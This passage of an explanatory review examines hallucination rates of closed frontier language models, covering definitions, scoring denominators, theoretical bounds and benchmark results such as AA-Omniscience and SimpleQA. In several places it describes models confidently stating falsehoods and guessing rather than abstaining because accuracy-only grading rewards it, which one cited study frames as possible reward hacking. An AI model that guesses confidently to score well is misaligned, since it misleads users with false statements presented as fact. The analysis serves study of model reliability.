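# Hallucination rates of closed frontier language models, and whether findings from open-weight models apply to them

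## What a hallucination rate measures, and what outsiders can see of a closed model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to look up facts, summarize documents and find sources. Their answers sometimes contain hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, either about the world or about a document the user supplied.

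The developers of the most used models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep them closed. Outsiders can send a closed model questions through an app or a programming interface (API), but cannot inspect its weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds. Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run, inspect and further train these open-weight models, though the training data may stay secret. Studying what happens inside a model when it hallucinates requires the weights, so outside researchers use open-weight models. It is far from obvious how much of what they find applies to closed models. That depends partly on what a published hallucination rate counts and on what outsiders can observe.

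### What counts as a hallucination

Most definitions of hallucination include confidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) refers to "confident, plausible falsehoods". *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) goes further and excludes any error that the model hedges appropriately, since the hedge tells the user that the answer is a guess. It adds that a model that hedges every answer equally gives the user no information about which answers to doubt.

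Researchers disagree more sharply about what a model's output should be checked against. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts an output as a hallucination only if it conflicts with the model's training data or with the text the model was given. It treats errors about the world as a separate problem, which it calls factuality. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might be asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and name Tokyo 2021. The answer is false but agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) would count it, because it compares each statement with established knowledge or with the supplied text.

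Outsiders can directly apply only the broader definition to closed models, because they cannot look up what the training data contained. Bang and colleagues worked around this by assuming that most advanced models had Wikipedia in their training data, and by asking about things that do not exist, which no training data could support.

Under the broad definition, testers measure several different failures. Errors of recall occur when the model answers from memory alone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

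Errors against a supplied document are different because the document contains the right answer. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that it approved the vaccine in 2019. Even a true statement can be an error of this kind. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Olympics were held according to the document, a model that answers "Paris" is wrong.

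Invented references are a special case of recall that a tester can check mechanically. Ravichander and colleagues asked models for academic papers supporting false claims, such as that chloroquine cures coronavirus, and looked up each title in a scholarly index. They acknowledge that this lookup catches papers that do not exist but misses real papers that do not support the claim. They also checked software packages that models imported into code against the official Python package list.

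A low rate on one of these tests is weak evidence of a low rate on the others. Ravichander and colleagues tested models from 2024 and before, and found that the share of false facts in GPT-4's output ranged from 4% to 86% depending on the task. Those models have since been superseded, but results still vary by subject. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) compared newer models across six fields in *AA-Omniscience*, a question set from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the top models in those fields came from three different developers. A hallucination rate therefore describes how a model performs on a particular set of questions.

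### Where errors enter in training

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, which advises life scientists, notes that the model also picks up the collection's mistakes and outdated facts. Even if the text were accurate and current, the model would still make errors. Models learn spelling almost perfectly because its patterns recur millions of times, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it once or never can only produce a plausible date.

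Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training strengthens those that score well. Post-training can raise or lower the error rate. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that reduced falsehoods such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Developers can also use it to teach abstention, which means saying "I don't know" or declining to answer. But post-training on human preferences also makes models prone to agree with the user, and fine-tuning on facts that were new to a model has raised its error rate in experiments. If developers select models by the share of questions answered correctly, a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will look better than one that sometimes abstains.

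When a model gives a wrong birthday, the cause may be a gap in knowledge left by pretraining, a tendency to guess that post-training strengthened, or both. Readers cannot tell which from the answer alone.

### Three denominators and a net score

Suppose a tester asks two models 100 questions each. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 40 right and 6 wrong, and abstains on 54.

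| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong-answer share | wrong ÷ all questions | 30% | 6% |
| Error rate when answering | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 30/90 = 33% | 6/46 = 13% |
| AA hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstentions) | 30/40 = 75% | 6/60 = 10% |
| Net score | right − wrong | 30 | 34 |

A is well ahead on accuracy, but B leads in every other row, though by only four points on the net score. The three percentages for A range from 30% to 75% even though they describe the same behavior, and a headline writer could call any of them its hallucination rate.

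The wrong-answer share is the chance that a user who asks one of these questions receives a false answer. The error rate when answering is the chance that an answer the model gives is wrong. The AA hallucination rate, the measure used by Artificial Analysis, is how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. A did so on 30 of the 40 questions it did not get right. The full formula of Jackson and colleagues also includes partially correct answers in the denominator. If the reference answer is 24.8 and the model gives 25, the grader marks the answer as partial, and it counts neither as correct nor as a hallucination.

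Because the AA rate excludes correct answers, it can be very high even for a very knowledgeable model. A model C that gets 90 questions right, gets 9 wrong and abstains on one has an AA hallucination rate of 90%, against 10% for B. Yet when C answers, it is wrong 9% of the time, compared with 13% for B. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who saw only one of them would choose a different model depending on which it was.

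The net score assumes that a wrong answer should lose as many points as a right answer gains. If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points, model A scores 60 − 30*L* and model B scores 40 − 6*L*. The two tie at *L* = 5/6, and B scores higher at any larger penalty. With a penalty of 3 points, which might suit a medical setting, A scores −30 and B scores 22. Kalai and colleagues give the general rule that guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for the plain net score and 75% for a penalty of 3. They propose stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust how readily it abstains.

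The rankings of real models can also reverse depending on the measure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI uses the share of wrong answers as its "rate of hallucination", which fell from 75% to 26%. Among only the questions each model tried, the share of wrong answers fell less, from 76% to 54%.

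Hallucination rates have no standard denominator. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), one of the two hallucination rates divides by responses minus abstentions, which gives the error rate when the model answers. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* instead divides by all responses that were not correct. Reporters mix up these definitions. A DeepLearning.AI news item, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, describes the Artificial Analysis rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but the figures it gives for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, would then add up to 142% of the answers.

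The AA rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Gemini did not get 46% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40 of every 100 questions. Claude Opus 4.5, with 43% accuracy and an AA rate of 58%, gave wrong answers to about 33. The 30-point gap in the AA rate is therefore a gap of about 7 points in the share of all questions answered wrongly. If neither model gave partial answers, both were wrong about 43% of the time when they answered, and Gemini had the higher net score. Both models have since been superseded.

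### What an outsider can see

Closed and open are the ends of a scale with several steps between them.

| Access | What the outsider gets | What it adds to the study of errors |
|---|---|---|
| App | Text from a finished product, with hidden instructions, search and filters mixed in | The errors that users actually meet |
| API text | Replies to prompts, with control over some settings | Large tests and repeated sampling |
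| Token probabilities | The model's probability for some pieces of text that could come next | A numerical signal of the model's uncertainty |
| Fine-tuning interface | A copy that the developer trains on the outsider's examples | Experiments on how training changes errors |
| Weights | All probabilities, all internal activity, a fixed version | Tests of what causes an error inside the model |
| Weights with training data | The text that the model learned from, often with training code | A check on whether the model ever saw the fact |

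The upper two rows are black-box access, and the lower two include white-box access, which gives access to the model's weights and internal activity. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call access between the two grey-box. The rows are not strictly cumulative, since a company can offer fine-tuning and still hide token probabilities. Charnock and colleagues also treat disclosure of training data separately from access to the model. Most outside evaluators work with black-box access, according to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

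*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to interpret even a closed model's text output with care. First, a closed product may contain hidden instructions, web search, filters and more than one model, so a tester cannot tell which component produced an error. Second, the developer can change the product without changing its name. In one case from 2023, results on a prime-number test changed by up to 60% between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The paper also cites work from 2025 that still found large differences between versions.

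Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are generally unsuitable for scientific evaluation. That seems too strong for hallucination rates, at least where the aim is to learn how often a product misleads its users. Users, like outside evaluators, interact with the whole product, and Michaelov and colleagues accept studies of deployed systems for that reason. Their objection applies much more strongly to explanations of why a closed model errs.

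Token probabilities would help with that, but not all APIs provide them. As of March 2026, some commercial APIs, including OpenAI's, returned them for a limited number of the most likely tokens and others returned none, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026). Asking the model to state its confidence isn't a reliable substitute, because the number it gives may not match its internal probability. A tester can instead ask the same question many times and count how often the answer changes, but this costs more.

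OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning of its models. On May 7, 2026, it told developers that organizations without a history of using the service could no longer start training jobs. Existing active customers can start them until January 6, 2027, according to an OpenAI email that a developer posted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

The makers of a few of the most open models, such as Pythia and OLMo, publish the training data along with the weights, so researchers can trace an error to its origin. Ravichander and colleagues searched public training collections and found that many invented software packages already appeared in them, so the model had learned the error from its data. When the model made false claims about where US senators studied, the correct fact was often in the data. Outsiders can't tell these two kinds of error apart in a closed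 model because they can't search its training data.

### Open or closed, lightly or heavily post-trained

A model's size and the extent of its fine-tuning can vary independently of whether its weights are public. Michaelov and colleagues come close to treating "open-weight" as shorthand for "simpler" when they describe closed models as "often larger and more heavily fine-tuned" than most open-weight ones. That may well be right on average, since people have published thousands of small models.

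Whether a model is open or closed depends on what its developer releases, and publishing the weights does not change what the model computes. Post-training can change the error rate a great deal, and both open and closed models vary in how much they receive. The original GPT-3 of 2020 was closed and had little post-training, and Pythia is open and has none. Today's flagship closed models and the leading open-weight models of 2026 are heavily post-trained. The open-weight models that Jackson and colleagues tested in late 2025 already included gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, which their developers post-trained to reason at length before answering.

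If a small open-weight model straight out of pretraining hallucinates more than a closed flagship, the gap may come from size, post-training, or a search tool running behind the API. To learn whether closed models differ as such, one would compare them with open-weight models of similar size and post-training. That is hard to do exactly because closed developers don't disclose their models' size or how they were post-trained.

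### Five things that can transfer

Whether a finding applies to closed models is several questions, because a study's results can hold for them in one respect but not in another.

- Level: the error rate itself is about the same. It often is not. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, the share of invented species that models treated as real ran from 0.5% for the closed gpt-5-nano to 92% for the small open-weight llama-3.2-3b-instruct.
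- Ranking: the order holds even where the rates differ. For example, the largest of three open-weight siblings errs least, and so does the largest of three closed ones.
- Direction of effect: the same change pushes errors the same way. For example, fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts raises the error rate in both.
- Mechanism: the same internal process causes the errors. For example, a signal that marks a name as familiar suppresses "I don't know" in both.
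- Detection tool: a method that catches one model's errors catches the other's. Tools that read a model's internal activity for signs of falsehood are a doubtful case, since Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which they generalized poorly.

An outsider can check the level and ranking of a closed model's hallucination rate using only its text output. Text is also enough to check the direction of an effect when the change is in the prompt, but a change in training requires access to a fine-tuning interface. A detection tool that uses only text can run on any model, but an outsider has to run one that uses internal activity on a surrogate, an open-weight model standing in for the closed one, and its success depends on how similar the two models are. Only the developer can examine the mechanism inside a closed model.

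## What theory predicts for any language model

Nearly every large language model, open or closed, is first trained to predict text. Several mathematical results rely on that fact, or on even weaker assumptions, regardless of whether the weights are public. Their conclusions hold for any closed model that meets their assumptions, even if no one can inspect it.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, asked how often a model would state falsehoods under ideal conditions, with error-free training data, an unchanging world and no misleading prompts. They considered only arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday, which can't be worked out from other facts by any rule. The fact that 17 is smaller than 252,395 follows from the rules of arithmetic, and they see no statistical reason for a model to get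 it wrong.

Kalai and Vempala's central premise is that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability occur with that same probability, on average, in the source of its training text. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration because predicting text well means matching how often people write things.

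Suppose a model has read a large collection of birthday announcements. The probability that the next announcement from the same source concerns someone the collection never mentioned is called the missing mass. Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of people mentioned exactly once, divided by the total number of announcements. If many people have appeared only once, the source probably includes many others who have not appeared at all.

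A calibrated model produces unseen statements about as often as its source does. It has no way to tell which of them are true, and for arbitrary facts the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. So almost all of the unseen statements it produces are false. On the further assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, Kalai and Vempala prove that, for at least 99% of possible training sets,

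hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Here *M* is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, *n* is the number of training documents, and miscalibration ranges from 0 for a calibrated model to 1.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the idea with birthdays. Suppose the training data contain 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else. *M* is then 20%, and a calibrated model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong. *M* is a percentage of statements, so a celebrity whose birthday appears 5,000 times counts 5,000 times, and *M* can be small even if most people in the data appear only once.

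The 2023 formula guarantees nothing in this example. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term alone subtracts 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the bound falls below zero. The formula suits facts like the stranger's lunch, where false combinations vastly outnumber true ones. Kalai and colleagues later proved a version for questions with a single right answer, which also allows "I don't know" as a reply. In that version the term shrinks to 2/364. With 100 million statements and perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18%, and the two-point gap below 20% is mostly an allowance for sampling error. They also show that at least one calibrated model has an error rate of no more than about 20%, so nobody can raise the guarantee much further.

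The bound differs by kind of fact. Country capitals appear often in training data, so *M* is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Details from obituaries or the minutes of town meetings may appear only once. Kalai and colleagues cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirms the link between facts seen once, calibration and hallucination.

References to books and articles fit this theory less well. Few should appear only once in the training data, because both authors' personal pages and indexes list them, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suspect that models lack the capacity to store so many titles reliably. If they are right, the cause of invented references varies with the model's size and quality, and a rate measured on a small open-weight model may be a poor guide to the rate for a closed flagship.

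A larger training collection would not necessarily help. In many kinds of data, a few items are very common and many are rare. Kalai and Vempala point out that in such data, the share appearing exactly once often stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which turns some repeated facts into facts seen once.

### Producing an answer and judging one

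The bound above covers one kind of error. Kalai and colleagues reached a more general result by comparing the task of producing a valid answer with that of judging whether an answer is valid. They show that if a calibrated model is bad at judging, it must also produce errors.

The argument sets the model an exam. Half of the exam consists of valid texts, sampled from the source of the training data, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half consists of plausible errors picked at random. If there are *E* plausible errors in all, the model "accepts" a text when it would produce that text with a probability above 1/*E*, and otherwise rejects it. The inequality is then

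error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the exam misjudged) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* is the number of valid texts. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration at this one threshold. It is the difference between how often the model produces texts that it accepts and how often the source does.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the model can answer wrongly on the exam. First, it may accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2*E*) of the exam, but the model accepts it only if it produces it with a probability above 1/*E*, which is more than twice the error's share of the exam. Second, the model may reject valid texts. Suppose the texts it rejects make up 30% of the source, and therefore 15% of the exam. A calibrated model must also produce rejected texts 30% of the time. Nearly all of that 30% must be errors, because there are few valid texts and the model gives each rejected one a probability of at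 most 1/*E*, so the model produces errors about twice as often as the 15% it got wrong on the exam.

An extreme case shows how the inequality behaves. Suppose a model is asked for the birthdays of people who do not appear in its training data, and that the source always states a date. The model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, which is below the 1/364 threshold, so the model rejects every answer and gets half of the exam wrong, while *δ* is zero. Each question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the error rate must be at least 2 × 50% − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

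The second model always replies "I don't know". It rejects every correct date, so it also misjudges half of the exam. Its only reply is one that the source never gives, so its calibration error, *δ*, is 100%. This pushes the theorem's lower bound on errors below zero, which is consistent with the model making no errors.

Kalai and colleagues expect *δ* to be small after pretraining in any model flexible enough to scale the probabilities of its accepted texts up or down. If a model produced those texts too often or too rarely, this scaling would improve its predictions, and training favors such improvements.

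Researchers can treat false statements as classification errors and apply what statisticians know about why classifiers fail. Classifiers fail when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, or when the model is unsuited to the task. The 2025 preprint from OpenAI gives an example of the second cause. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 each time, because it receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spells the word out and counts correctly. Reasoning corrects that error but cannot reveal a stranger's birthday. A closed model trained on much the same web data as open models will have many of the same gaps.

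### Why models keep guessing

Such errors originate in pretraining, but developers then work hard to remove them. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and each confidently gave a different wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way the field grades models. When only correct answers count, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, scores replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an "I don't know" might score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

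Their remedy is to charge *L* points for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention 0, a model that has probability *p* of being right expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

by answering. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), the threshold given earlier. To make answering pay only above some confidence *t*, set *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) and solve for the penalty, which gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

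| Confidence threshold *t* | Penalty *t*/(1 − *t*) | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A model that is 60% sure should answer when the penalty is 1 and abstain when it is 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 has 3.)

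Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the incentive to reduce errors, using four closed models that have since been superseded (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA twice, then compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This check reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 36% for Grok. When each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, the check raised scores instead, with Grok's average rising from 0.02 to 0.21. A developer would therefore have kept the check if judging it by the penalized score, but not if judging it by accuracy.

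In another part of the experiment, the scoring was explained in the question itself. Where the terms were equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered. So telling a model the stakes isn't enough to make it weigh them properly, although the models did abstain more as the stakes rose.

The experiment demonstrates that grading on accuracy discourages abstention. It is harder to establish whether grading made these models guess, because a model may also give a false answer when it misjudges what it knows. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and bad incentives as causes, but do not separate them empirically. The study proposes to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer.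 The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest reply looks different in each case.

Others doubt that companies will adopt the remedy. Tangermann's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* reports that Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, thinks the industry has no economic incentive to fix the problem. This is a prediction about companies and doesn't challenge the mathematics. OpenAI's small models are some evidence against it, since the newer one abstained on more than half of SimpleQA and its predecessor almost never did, but one pair of small models isn't enough to show what the industry will do.

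### From a base model to a closed product

Both bounds subtract miscalibration, so they constrain a model only if it is close to calibrated. A base model, which has only been pretrained, plausibly is. But users of closed models almost always get a post-trained one, and a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, shows calibration on multiple-choice questions worsening after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala see their theorem as an explanation of why developers need post-training, which can lower the hallucination rate but worsen calibration. They warn against reading the theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

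Losing calibration does not necessarily prevent hallucination, because a model can lose it by becoming overconfident as well as by abstaining more. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) identify a simpler condition behind hallucination. They call it innovation and define it as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. A model that only repeats its training data never hallucinates, but under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about facts, a model that innovates very probably will, whether or not it is calibrated.

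Das and Srivastava also prove that no amount of training data can end hallucination as long as the model innovates. The original theorem left open the possibility that enough data could, because under its weaker set of assumptions, the bound no longer rules out zero hallucination once the training collection is large enough.

Their definition of a fact limits how widely this result applies. For a model trained on text from Wikipedia, a statement counts as true if Wikipedia contains it and as a hallucination if not, and all unseen statements are assumed equally likely to be true. This describes strangers' birthdays reasonably well, but it poorly describes a model drawing a correct conclusion from two things it has read, which is much of what people now use these models for.

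Abstention is the more practical way to avoid hallucinations. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain, although accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. The preprint gives the deliberately crude example of a system that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is of little use for new questions.

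How often a model abstains can depend on a single instruction. In the *Nature* paper, GPT-5-mini got 16% of SimpleQA right and 21% wrong under the standard prompt, and abstained on the remaining 63%. When the prompt included a statement that abstaining would earn nothing, the model got 22% right and 77% wrong, and abstained on only 1.5%. Its weights were the same in both runs, so no theorem about pretraining could have predicted which of the two error rates a user would see.

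The theory does not yield a hallucination rate for a closed model, because the developers of the leading closed models do not provide the necessary inputs. Calculating *M* requires the training data, and calculating *δ* requires samples of those data and the model's probabilities for whole answers. The theorem also assumes that questions ask about people as often as the training source mentions them, but test questions have a different mix. SimpleQA, for example, includes a question about when a particular Mexican politician served as vice president.

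The theory supports applying the direction of an effect from open-weight models to closed ones, but not the hallucination rate itself. Models should err or abstain more often on facts that are rare in public text than on common ones, which anyone can test on a closed model by asking about both kinds. Web search should help with rare facts that are online, but when the search fails, a test that counts only correct answers still rewards guessing.

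### The argument from computability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) reaches a much broader conclusion without mentioning calibration or training data. It uses diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. The proof pairs each model in a list with a different question, and defines the correct answer to that question to differ from the model's answer. Every model in the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. The paper extends the argument to infinitely many questions per model, and then to every model that a computer could run.

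This result applies to closed models because, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, it holds for any architecture, training method or prompt. The paper also states that the proof assumes someone can define a truth from outside the list of models. The proof constructs that truth solely to contradict those models, and it gives no reason to think that the questions people ask about medicine or tax law have answers of this sort.

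The argument also appears to conflict with OpenAI's claim that hallucination is avoidable, because the two sides count abstentions differently. In the computability proofs, a model fails whenever its output differs from the correct answer, so "I don't know" is normally a failure too. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate. Any sentence it produces is wrong, and the paper treats a refusal as a failure to complete the task. Kalai and colleagues would accept the refusal as valid. The definition used here supports them because it requires a false statement presented as fact. Under that definition, the computability result shows only that no model can answer everything correctly.

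Even those errors might almost never occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a somewhat stronger version of the theorem, in which every model gets infinitely many inputs wrong under the same fixed set of correct answers. It then argues that the probability of encountering such an input can still be made tiny. For example, a model could fail on every question longer than a billion characters, of which there are infinitely many, without any user noticing.

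*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) concludes that, if the computability argument is correct, the practical goal should be to manage and disclose hallucinations rather than eliminate them. This is sensible advice, but the argument is a weak reason for it because it holds whether a model misleads its users daily or almost never.

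## Benchmark tests of closed models run from outside

Outsiders measure a particular closed model's error rate by sending it questions and checking its replies, since no theorem gives that rate. They ask for short factual answers, long answers with citations, and summaries of supplied documents, and they also repeat easy questions many times. Most testers deliberately favor questions that some current models get wrong, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. The resulting error rates are probably higher than people would see on everyday questions, and are more useful for comparing models on the same test.

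### Short questions answered from memory

AA-Omniscience is the question set behind the AA hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues built the first version with an automated agent, which read authoritative publications and wrote questions with one short answer that only an expert should know. The agent then revised or dropped vague questions. For example, one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the agent narrowed it by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The agent also tested the questions on models from many developers to check that the questions were hard enough.

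In AA-Omniscience, the model being tested has no search tool or documents. The prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A judge model then compares the reply with the reference answer. The invitation to abstain matters, since a single line in the prompt changed how often GPT-5-mini guessed on SimpleQA. Chatbot users rarely invite the model to abstain, so they may see more guessing than AA-Omniscience scores suggest.

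Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026, with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed the 600 questions it had published with the first version, along with questions that had become too easy to separate the models. It also added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. Most models score lower on the new set, and the firm warns against comparing scores directly across versions.

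Publishing a test's questions lets other people check it, but also lets developers train on them, either on purpose or by accident when they collect text from the web. Artificial Analysis therefore publishes some questions and keeps the rest private. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* compares the net scores of 86 models on the two groups. The correlation is 0.991, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and the average difference is 0.2 points. This is good evidence that the public questions are a fair sample of the whole, but weaker evidence that developers do not train on them, because the firm made the comparison at launch, when the new public questions had just appeared.

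The table combines the leading scores from early December 2026 with some from the test's launch in November 2025. The wrong-answer shares and error rates when answering were calculated from the published accuracy, AA hallucination rates and net scores.

| Model | Test version | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Error rate when answering | AA hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
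| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 1.0 | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 1.0 | 39% | 39% | 50% | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.0 | 36% | 31% | 46% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 1.1 | at most 65% | 1–4% | at least 2% | 4% | at most 64 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy and net score, yet its AA hallucination rate is about 14 times that of Gemini 4 Carbon because it leaves few questions unanswered. Of every 100 questions, Fable fails to get 21 fully right, and it answers 12 of those 21 wrongly, which gives the rate of 57%. The leaderboard lists Fable with a "default fallback", so another model may have answered some of the questions.

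Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have AA rates of 4%. Fable has the three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, at different effort settings, so neither Gemini model can score above 64. At an AA rate of 4%, a net score of 64 or less means an accuracy of at most about 65%. Each Gemini model must therefore abstain or give only a partial answer on at least a third of the questions, compared with about 9% for Fable.

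If the penalty for a wrong answer were three points instead of one, the ranking could change. Fable's score would fall to 43, while a Gemini model that got half of the questions right would score 44.

The best net score rose from 4.8 to 67 in about a year, even though the revision made the questions harder. Both scores belong to Anthropic models, the first to Claude Opus 4.1 and the second to Fable. The share of questions answered wrongly fell from 31% to 12% because Fable answered far more of them correctly. The AA rate, however, rose from 48% to 57%. When Fable didn't give a correct answer, it was no more likely to abstain than Opus 4.1, although the questions it still misses may be unusually misleading.

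Google's models improved in a different way. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered about 40 of every 100 questions wrong, and the two Gemini 4 models answer at most about four wrong. A drop that large requires the models to decline to answer much more often, whether or not their accuracy changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports rates of 22% to 94% for 26 top models on what appears to be the same test. The lowest published rate therefore fell from 26% to 22% and then to 4%.

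Artificial Analysis also changed its judge model between the two versions, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores rose slightly when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its wider Intelligence Index in August, but an effect of that size cannot explain a gain of 62 points.

Whether a model's weights were public did not by itself make the model more or less likely to guess. In November 2025, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B had an AA rate of 51%, close to that of Claude Opus 4.1 and far below GPT-5's 81%. Jackson and colleagues reported at launch that it also had a higher net score than the larger open-weight Kimi K2 models. Larger open-weight models tended to get more answers right, with Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 at the top, but were not always more reliable.

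By December 2026, LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest AA rate, 8%. Judging by its name, it has about 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model that small can store few expert facts, so its rate is presumably low because it declines most questions. A model that never answered would have an AA rate of zero, so the rate is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

*SimpleQA*, another recall test, which Kalai and colleagues used, leaned toward particular topics and question formats. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) filters and edits it down to 1,000 questions and gives the judge better instructions. When the revised test launched in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Two months later, the model came third for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but its frequent guessing kept it from leading on net score.

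Google's FACTS suite includes a recall test called FACTS Parametric. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the questions reflect topics that many users asked about, and Wikipedia must support every answer. The testers then kept only the questions that were difficult for models. Wikipedia is very likely to be in a model's training data, so a wrong answer suggests a failure of recall. An error on AA-Omniscience is harder to interpret, since the specialist source may not have been in a closed model's training data.

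### Long answers with citations

Web search has made short factual questions much easier for models. GPT-5 with reasoning and search answered 95.1% of the original SimpleQA correctly. About 3% of the questions are thought to be faulty, so this is close to the highest score possible. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *HalluHard* as a reason for testing longer answers.

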